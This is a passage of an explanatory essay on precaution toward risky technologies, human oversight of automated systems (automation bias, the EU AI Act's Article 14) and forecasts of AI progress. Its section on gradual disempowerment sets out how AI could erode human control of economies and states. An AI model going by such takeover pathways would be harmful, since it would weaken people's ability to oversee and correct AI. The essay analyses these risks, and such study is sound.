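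The best choice is often the same over a wide range of probabilities, which matters because the 20% figure may look falsely precise and nobody at Asilomar could have estimated the chance of danger. If the tests catch half of unsafe products, waiting is the best choice whether that chance is 10% or 30%.

Three other assumptions matter more. The first is that the tests never reject a safe product. If they rejected a tenth of safe products, the break-even rate would rise from 13% to about 25%. The second is that the loss is permanent. If the maker could withdraw an unsafe product after losing only 30, releasing it now would be worth 74, slightly more than waiting for perfect tests. Collingridge favored technologies that are easy to correct for this reason. The third is that no rival releases the same product in the meantime.

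For waiting to have this kind of value, people must also be able to learn from it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the opportunity to learn as a condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Without that opportunity, the maker can only choose between releasing the product now and never releasing it. Releasing now is better at a 20% chance of danger, but at 30% its expected value is −20, so the maker should give the product up. The same calculation applies to a drug, a bacterium or an AI model that its developer tests before release.

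### The precautionary principle

Governments adopted a less mathematical version of the same idea, the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed to its weak form, which holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This would have been useful in 1926, when American sales of leaded petrol resumed after a suspension of several months. A government committee of experts had found no good grounds for a ban, although nobody yet knew what small doses would do over many years. But the weak form does not specify how much precaution is enough.

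The strong form of the principle forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. A group of scientists and campaigners meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 moved towards this by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In the example above, the tests catch half of all dangers, and a product that passes them still has about an 11% chance of being unsafe. A strict rule would ban it and give up an expected value of 42.

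The usual objection is that people also die because of delay. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and in 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine against it, withdrew the vaccine from the American market because it caused a bowel blockage in roughly one infant in 10,000. This was sensible in the United States, where few children died of rotavirus, but the virus was killing around half a million children a year, mostly in poor countries. The main replacements arrived around 2006 and took years longer to reach many of those countries. Their makers tested each one in a trial of more than 60,000 infants to rule out a similar risk, which suggests how long it can take to learn about a rare harm.

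The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong precautionary principle forbids every choice, since inaction and regulation also carry dangers. He is right if the principle covers all risks equally. A narrower rule is easier to defend. It would require strong evidence of safety when the worst outcome is both catastrophic and permanent and the benefits can be obtained in other ways. Recombinant DNA did not clearly meet these conditions, because its benefits were large and hard to get by other means.

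### Experiments that create the danger they study

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new abilities or strengthen those it has. The disputed kind makes viruses more infectious or more deadly. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu viruses to spread between ferrets through the air. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic. In January 2012 flu researchers began a planned 60-day pause in this work, which lasted a year.

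After a series of accidents at its own laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, the US government paused new funding that October for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects.

Three years of study did much less to settle the matter than the Asilomar tests had. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied with a figure millions of times lower. Laboratories had recorded too few accidents to determine with confidence which estimate was closer.

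Researchers can answer some of the questions more safely by studying a single viral protein or a strain that cannot spread. But the most direct way to learn whether a few mutations would let a virus spread through the air is to make the virus and test it. Rowe and Martin could use a mouse virus as a stand-in because they were asking about a general mechanism. Researchers studying what H5N1 itself can do have fewer substitutes, and if the virus escaped during a test, it could cause the pandemic that the test was meant to help prevent.

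The American pause also covered only public funding in one country. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) warned that advances in science and technology were speeding up gain-of-function experiments.

### The gene-edited babies

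In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 to protect them from HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics could already prevent him from passing it on, so the girls had little to gain. An international meeting of scientists had said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to make such babies until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society.

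The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) treats the case as proof that ethical agreement means little without enforcement. Its claim that He acted "in the absence of binding rules" is slightly too simple, because Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though they carried no criminal penalties of their own. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

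The voluntary restraint partly held. One person was enough to break it, but no other scientist is known to have followed He Jiankui, whose experiment led to the birth of three children. The 1974 pause was much easier to keep, because few laboratories could splice genes and they watched one another. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, the gene-editing tool used in the experiment, and He Jiankui kept his work largely secret.

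He Jiankui could have learned a good deal by waiting. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University reported that CRISPR often caused human embryos to lose all or much of a chromosome. They never implanted those embryos. Such work can reveal gross damage, but not how an edited person will fare at 60 or what that person's grandchildren will inherit. Some of that can be learned only from edited people, if it is ever learned.

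### Mirror life

Mirror life is the most extreme case of the problem. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In theory it would work just like its natural twin, as long as it found food it could use.

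According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), a mirror bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check. Most antibiotics would probably fail, because they fit molecules of the natural handedness. New drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every species and habitat the bacterium might reach.

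Scientists raised this possibility in 1992, but funders still saw mirror cells as an interesting challenge. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 to two universities that aimed to design, build and "safely deploy" them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror life and changed their minds, argued in *Science* that nobody should create it "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

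Compared with the waiting example, the choice to hold back from making mirror life is unusually easy. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Holding back would therefore sacrifice little, while going ahead could do enormous harm. There is also time, since WHO estimates that the ability to make mirror life is at least a decade away. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, gave a range of 10 to 30 years and reported in July that no group was known to be trying.

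Experts agree less about how to stop the creation of mirror organisms. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) reports a poll of professionals who would conduct or regulate such research. When asked whether to prohibit work aimed at creating mirror organisms, 27% said yes, 31% said no and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering rules.

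The restraint so far consists mainly of promises and advice. Several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found in February that major scientific bodies had not put one in place. That month, an American and a Chinese non-governmental group jointly stated that mirror organisms "should never be created" (NTI, 2026). *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on red lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours a code of conduct and voluntary commitments first, then stronger government action.

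It is hard to decide where research should stop, because the steps towards a mirror cell have other uses. A mirror ribosome, for example, is a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It could make useful drugs cheaply, but it might also be the hardest part of building a mirror organism. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant suggested making it a red line, while others thought large obstacles would remain even after somebody had made one.

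A ban on the final step alone would hold back science very little, but it would leave rule-breakers close to their goal, as He Jiankui was in 2018. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that prevention must include China and other scientific powers, since the materials and skills are available around the world and secrecy would not work.

Researchers can settle some of the scientific questions without building anything dangerous, because an experiment gives the same result when every molecule in it is replaced by its mirror image. To learn whether penicillin would kill a mirror bacterium, a chemist can test mirror-image penicillin on an ordinary one. Likewise, if an ordinary bacterium can live on mirror-image food, its mirror twin could live on natural food. Immunologists can also expose human cells to fragments of mirror molecules. Ireland describes a list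 of low-risk experiments drawn up by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

These tests could make the danger look more or less serious, and evidence that the immune system copes well would matter a great deal. But they cannot show how a whole mirror organism would spread through soil, oceans and the bodies of millions of species. Only releasing one would fully show that, and if it proved dangerous, it would be too late to use what had been learned. Berg's committee could ask scientists to wait until they knew more, because they could learn most of what they needed from experiments with harmless bacteria and mice. The scientists who warned against mirror life have set a condition that safe experiments may never meet, so their pause may have to be permanent.

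## People overseeing automated systems, 1983 to the present

Tests before release cannot find every fault, so organisations also rely on people to watch a system in use and step in when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this is harder than it sounds. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers had automated the routine work. She observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

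The operator of such a plant has to watch the machinery and take over in an emergency. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. A skilled operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. After months of only watching, the skilled operator may have become a beginner again, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. He will also know less about the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

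Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments since the 1940s had shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

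Bainbridge called overseeing an automatic system "an impossible task". Engineers usually install such a system because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits her account closely. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors at night over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had very little experience flying by hand at that altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never worked out what was wrong. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

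Flying has become far safer as cockpits have become more automated. If automation cut the number of emergencies from 100 a year to 10 but raised the share that crews mishandle from 5% to 20%, accidents would fall from five a year to two. Automation can therefore make a system safer while making people less able to handle its failures, which matters most if a single failure could be catastrophic.

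Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought computers should make their faults obvious instead of compensating for them until it is too late. If operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, it should work at a speed and by methods they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Some failures take only seconds, which is too fast to meet the speed condition in Wiener's argument. For these she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the cost of failure was unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

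### Automation bias

People who work with an automated system tend to trust it too much and check it too little, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to report, while students without it missed only 3% of the same problems. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

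Automated systems can mislead experts too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they got most of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

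The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Researchers watched London police test cameras that compared faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Officers judged 26 of the system's 42 matches credible, but only 8 were verifiably correct. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites this case in a review of how people work with algorithms.

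People also reject good advice. American judges often detain defendants whom a risk-scoring program recommends releasing, and Green cites evidence that they do this more often to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical will not solve the problem, because they have to doubt the right recommendations.

Some reviewers catch an automated system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. For a time a technical fault produced wrong scores, and researchers later found that the staff had overridden many of them. The staff could compare each score with the caller's account and the family's records, so they had some basis for doubting it.

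### The colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors lost skill after they began working with AI. Doctors use colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but only on randomly chosen days. The researchers could therefore compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after.

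| Period | Colonoscopies | Share finding at least one adenoma |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, in doctors' unaided detection rate in colonoscopies. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors who took part had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

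The last row of the table is puzzling because these doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had found without it a few months before, whereas earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because working with AI had already made the doctors in the comparison group worse. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

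The doctors were also busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that this could have affected the results.

Doctors with decades of practice also seem unlikely to lose much skill in three months. They may have paid less attention on days when the AI was off, which would still harm patients but would be easier for hospitals to correct than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI in a random order. Until someone runs them, the study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but weak evidence of how much AI reduces that performance.

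### What European law asks of the human reviewer

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). This right could cover a refused loan, but not a film recommendation.

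An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company could have an employee approve every automated decision without reading it. European regulators have said that such rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement. The EU's highest court narrowed the gap further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*,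 notes that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Britain has since adopted a similar test in its own law, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating system design. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Some of it may be built into the system, and some left to the organisation that uses it.

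Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- **(a)** understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- **(b)** stay aware of automation bias
- **(c)** interpret its output correctly
- **(d)** decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- **(e)** intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a safe state"

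The first three clauses concern oversight, and the last two give the overseer some control. Clause (e) works only if a safe state exists. A factory robot can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight cannot, as Bainbridge pointed out.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the rule need not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under the law, and those are among the settings where a mistaken match can do the most harm.

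These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery has until August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and some systems used by public authorities have until August 2030. There is therefore no record yet of whether Article 14 works.

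### Rules that protect the system from criticism

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials kept their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely. Green found little evidence that people could perform the role any of these policies gave them.

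The measures listed in Article 14 of the EU AI Act show why human oversight is difficult. Telling people about automation bias does not remove it, since studies have found that it persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Letting people override the algorithm helps only if they override the right decisions.

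A little arithmetic shows how demanding that last condition is. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If every mistake is equally costly, the reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a human reviewer corrects 60% of a system's wrong decisions and overturns 5% of its right ones. If the system makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects 120 and adds 40, which reduces the total to 120. If a better system makes only 50 mistakes, the same reviewer corrects 30 and adds about 48, which raises the total to about 68. The reviewer adds more mistakes than they correct once the system's error rate falls below about 8%. But some mistakes are much worse than others, and a reviewer who prevents a few wrongful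 imprisonments may be worth having even if they add many smaller errors.

Green also complains that ineffective oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, when passing sentence. The court knew the program had flaws but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, partly because the judge would have given the same sentence without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it may change a sentence, so the court still had to decide whether the scores were good enough for that.

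Oversight rules also affect who gets the blame. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after a facial recognition program wrongly matched him to a blurry image of the thief. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators. They should have done better, but they had not chosen to buy the program, which the chief had said would misidentify people about 96% of the time if used on its own.

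Green's evidence gives strong reason to be suspicious of untested oversight, but it does not show that human review is useless. A person who contests a decision may supply a fact the system never had, such as that a debt belonged to someone else with the same name. This gives the reviewer an advantage over the machine without having to be better at prediction. Green replies that such appeals come after the harm and that many people will not know how to make them.

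### Making overseers better at the job

Training can reduce automation bias even if it cannot eliminate it. It works best when people practise on cases where the system is wrong, since an overseer who has never seen a failure may not recognise one. Another method, which Green counts among the more promising, is to make reviewers reach a provisional decision before they see the system's advice. This takes more work because the reviewer does the whole job.

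Even well-trained reviewers also need enough time to judge each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by a computer over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process.

An overseer with the authority to refuse may still be afraid to use it. If employees must write a justification only when they disagree with the system, most will learn to agree. Manheim and Homewood describe human reviewers who only tick a box, in systems that were not designed to take their judgment into account. They accept that a human reviewer can provide real control, but think the organisation should have to show how.

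Auditing the overseers would provide some of that evidence. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and recording how many the screeners find. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The airport method avoids this problem because it simulates a weapon in the luggage rather than a fault in the scanner.

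Counting how often a reviewer disagrees with the system is a much poorer audit, because a good reviewer of a very accurate system would almost always agree with it. Some regulators treat a reviewer who does so as a rubber stamp. An auditor has to know how often the reviewer was right to disagree.

Green would require an agency to test people and the algorithm together before adopting it, then publish the results and get approval from the public or an elected body. He bases his model partly on Cambridge, Massachusetts, which once set up a residents' board to judge recombinant DNA research. Since 2018, city departments there have needed the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. Green thinks responsibility lies with the people who choose the system, and this approach puts the decision with them. It would also slow the adoption of useful systems, and elected bodies can approve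 bad ones.

### Losing influence without a revolt

Suppose that every reviewer did the job well and every machine obeyed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could still lose control of its future. Butler had feared that people would come to depend on machines. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned that economies, governments and cultures would stop depending on people. Their argument has six steps:

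1. Large social systems such as economies and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
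5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to the rest.
6. People could eventually be unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The second step, that people have influence partly because their work is needed, is the most original. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out orders. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to pay for schools, whether or not it cares about its citizens. No society has ever done without human labour, so it is hard to know how much of people's influence comes from being needed and how much from their legal rights.

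Competition would push companies to let AI make decisions, and the share of the economy that serves people could shrink. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. If the economy grew to ten times its size and people's spending only doubled, their share would fall to 14%. They would be richer, but most of the economy would no longer produce things for them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

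Early prosperity would not rule this out. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over every task.

For states, the main comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil can ignore its citizens more easily than one that has to tax them. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies could end up in the same position, and automated police and armies would remove the need for people who might disobey. Elections could continue, with politicians choosing among options that AI systems had prepared and few people understood.

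The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep such an idea going without human followers. These systems could also test millions of messages to find the ones people can't resist.

The competition between states that Dafoe described in 2015 also exists between companies and between individuals, and it pushes all of them to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues would require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such rules to be stopgaps, because people will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them.

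### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The systems might restrain one another. If AI took people's jobs, for example, voters could make the government tax the profits from AI and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the government for their income just when it needed them less. Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades.

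But people can hold political power without being economically needed. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments are careful not to cut their pensions, because retirees vote. Norway has stayed firmly democratic since it found oil in 1969. It already had strong institutions and an honest civil service by then, which suggests that it matters whether these come before the oil. These examples show that at least some groups can keep their rights for some decades after they stop being economically needed. They do not show what would happen if almost nobody were needed, since governments that pay pensions still rely on younger workers and Norway still taxes its citizens.

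People might also keep their influence through ownership. If they held shares in AI companies, they could be rich without working. One objection is that owners can lose their position when the economy changes quickly, as English landowners lost theirs to industrialists. Many of the landowners' descendants stayed wealthy, so the precedent is fairly mild, but most people today own too little to live on in any case.

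A harder objection for Kulveit and colleagues is that capable, obedient AI should help people notice the problem and organise against it. A citizen could ask an AI system to read a thousand-page bill and explain whom it would hurt. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI "delegates" to represent people's interests. But advice alone does not free companies from a race in which any company that slows down by itself falls behind. The outcome then depends on whether AI makes agreements easier to negotiate and enforce, and there is very little evidence on that question.

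*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment, a financial crisis or a political revolt could stop the process before it became permanent. But the gradual account in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes small disruptions, which weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. A crisis might therefore stop the process or complete it, depending on how much power people still had when it came.

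### What happened in 2026

European lawmaking in 2026 offers some evidence for both sides. Governments postponed the rules for high-risk AI, which left companies free to put these systems into hiring, lending and policing for another 16 months before the oversight duties apply. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of gap between technology and regulation to speed up the replacement of people. But lawmakers were still willing to forbid a use of AI that most people find repugnant. FPF notes that the amendment that postponed the rules also banned certain AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

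The European Commission had also proposed weakening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected in March that the change would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the proposal, which it took as a sign that policymakers were listening. The matter is not settled, since the law firm Freshfields does not expect agreement on the wider package until the first half of 2027.

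These events provide little evidence about the later steps of the argument, because European governments still depend on human workers and taxpayers. A better test would track the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how well elections and other democratic processes still influence policy. The first is easy to misread because, by some measures, workers' share of American income has been falling since about 2000, long before AI could do much office work.

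Their theory would gain real support if governments that came to rely on AI revenue then became less responsive to their citizens than similar governments that did not. By the time this was clear, the citizens would have less power to reverse it. Companies can hand more decisions to AI without first settling whether the theory is right, and by late 2026 they and their critics openly disagreed about how far to go.

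## How well the course of AI has been foreseen, 2016 to 2026

The time left to settle that disagreement depends partly on how fast AI improves. Popper argued that nobody can predict future discoveries, and Collingridge advised societies to rely less on prediction. AI is a good test of both views because researchers and forecasters have put dates and probabilities on particular achievements since 2016, and many of those dates have passed.

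### Eight forecasts and their outcomes

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median forecast was that it would take until about 2050 for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, compared with 90 for the best student.

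The same researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), robots were still too slow in November 2026, when the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted that they would reach roughly human speed in 2027.

The survey's longer-range dates depended heavily on the wording of the question. The median answer was 2061 among researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 among those asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same thing. In a larger survey in 2023, the dates were earlier, 2047 and 2116, but still 69 years apart.

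Forecasters competing for prize money also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sponsored a contest to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. The best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. A Google model reached 50.3% in June 2022.

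In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. After exchanging arguments, they estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The median expert said 8.6% and the median superforecaster 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, which is stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single unlikely event.

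Other forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The same year John Zimmer, Lyft's president, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

Forecasts for 2025 were closer. In a survey held around the start of that year, the median forecast was that by December AI would fix 88% of the software faults in a test called SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 81%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) cite this survey in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which assesses AI 2027, a scenario they helped write and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. They found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later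 raised that estimate to about 75%.

| Year | How people made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Survey of AI researchers | AI matches the best Putnam entrants in about 2050 | 2025 | About 25 years too late |
| 2016 | Same survey | Robots fold laundry at a shop worker's speed by about 2022 | Not by November 2026 | At least 4 years too early |
| 2016 | Hinton's remark at a conference | No need to train more radiologists | Record number of American training places in 2025 | Wrong so far |
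| 2016 | Zimmer's essay | Most Lyft rides self-driving by 2021 | Almost none in 2021 | At least 5 years too early |
| 2021 | Tournament with prizes | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | About 3 years too late |
| 2022 | Tournament with discussion | 2.3% or 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Much too doubtful |
| 2025 | Survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December | 81% | 7 points too high |
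| 2025 | Detailed scenario | A set of numbers for 2025 | 65–75% of the predicted pace | Too fast |

Hinton's and Zimmer's forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so these eight forecasts cannot show how large a typical error is. Still, people clearly underestimated AI in mathematics and overestimated it in driving and in the workplace. One likely reason is that a computer can attempt millions of mathematics problems and check many of the answers automatically, whereas a self-driving car has to cope with rare events on real streets, where a mistake can kill someone. People knew both facts in 2016, but few concluded that AI would advance faster in mathematics than in driving.

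Some people foresaw the kind of thing that would happen. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved major mathematical problems, including the Millennium Problems, which carry prizes of $1 million each. They thought this was a remote prospect, but it had happened by September 2026, when Aaronson wrote.

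### What scaling laws can predict

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They measure the model's prediction error, or loss, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, which would rise to 1.39 if the probability were one quarter.

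Scaling laws relate this loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of about 1.94. Making N and D ten times larger takes 100 times the computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

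Progress of this kind is expensive, but developers can calculate it in advance. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

A model's loss did not show what the model would be able to do. When OpenAI published a graph of its models' losses in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

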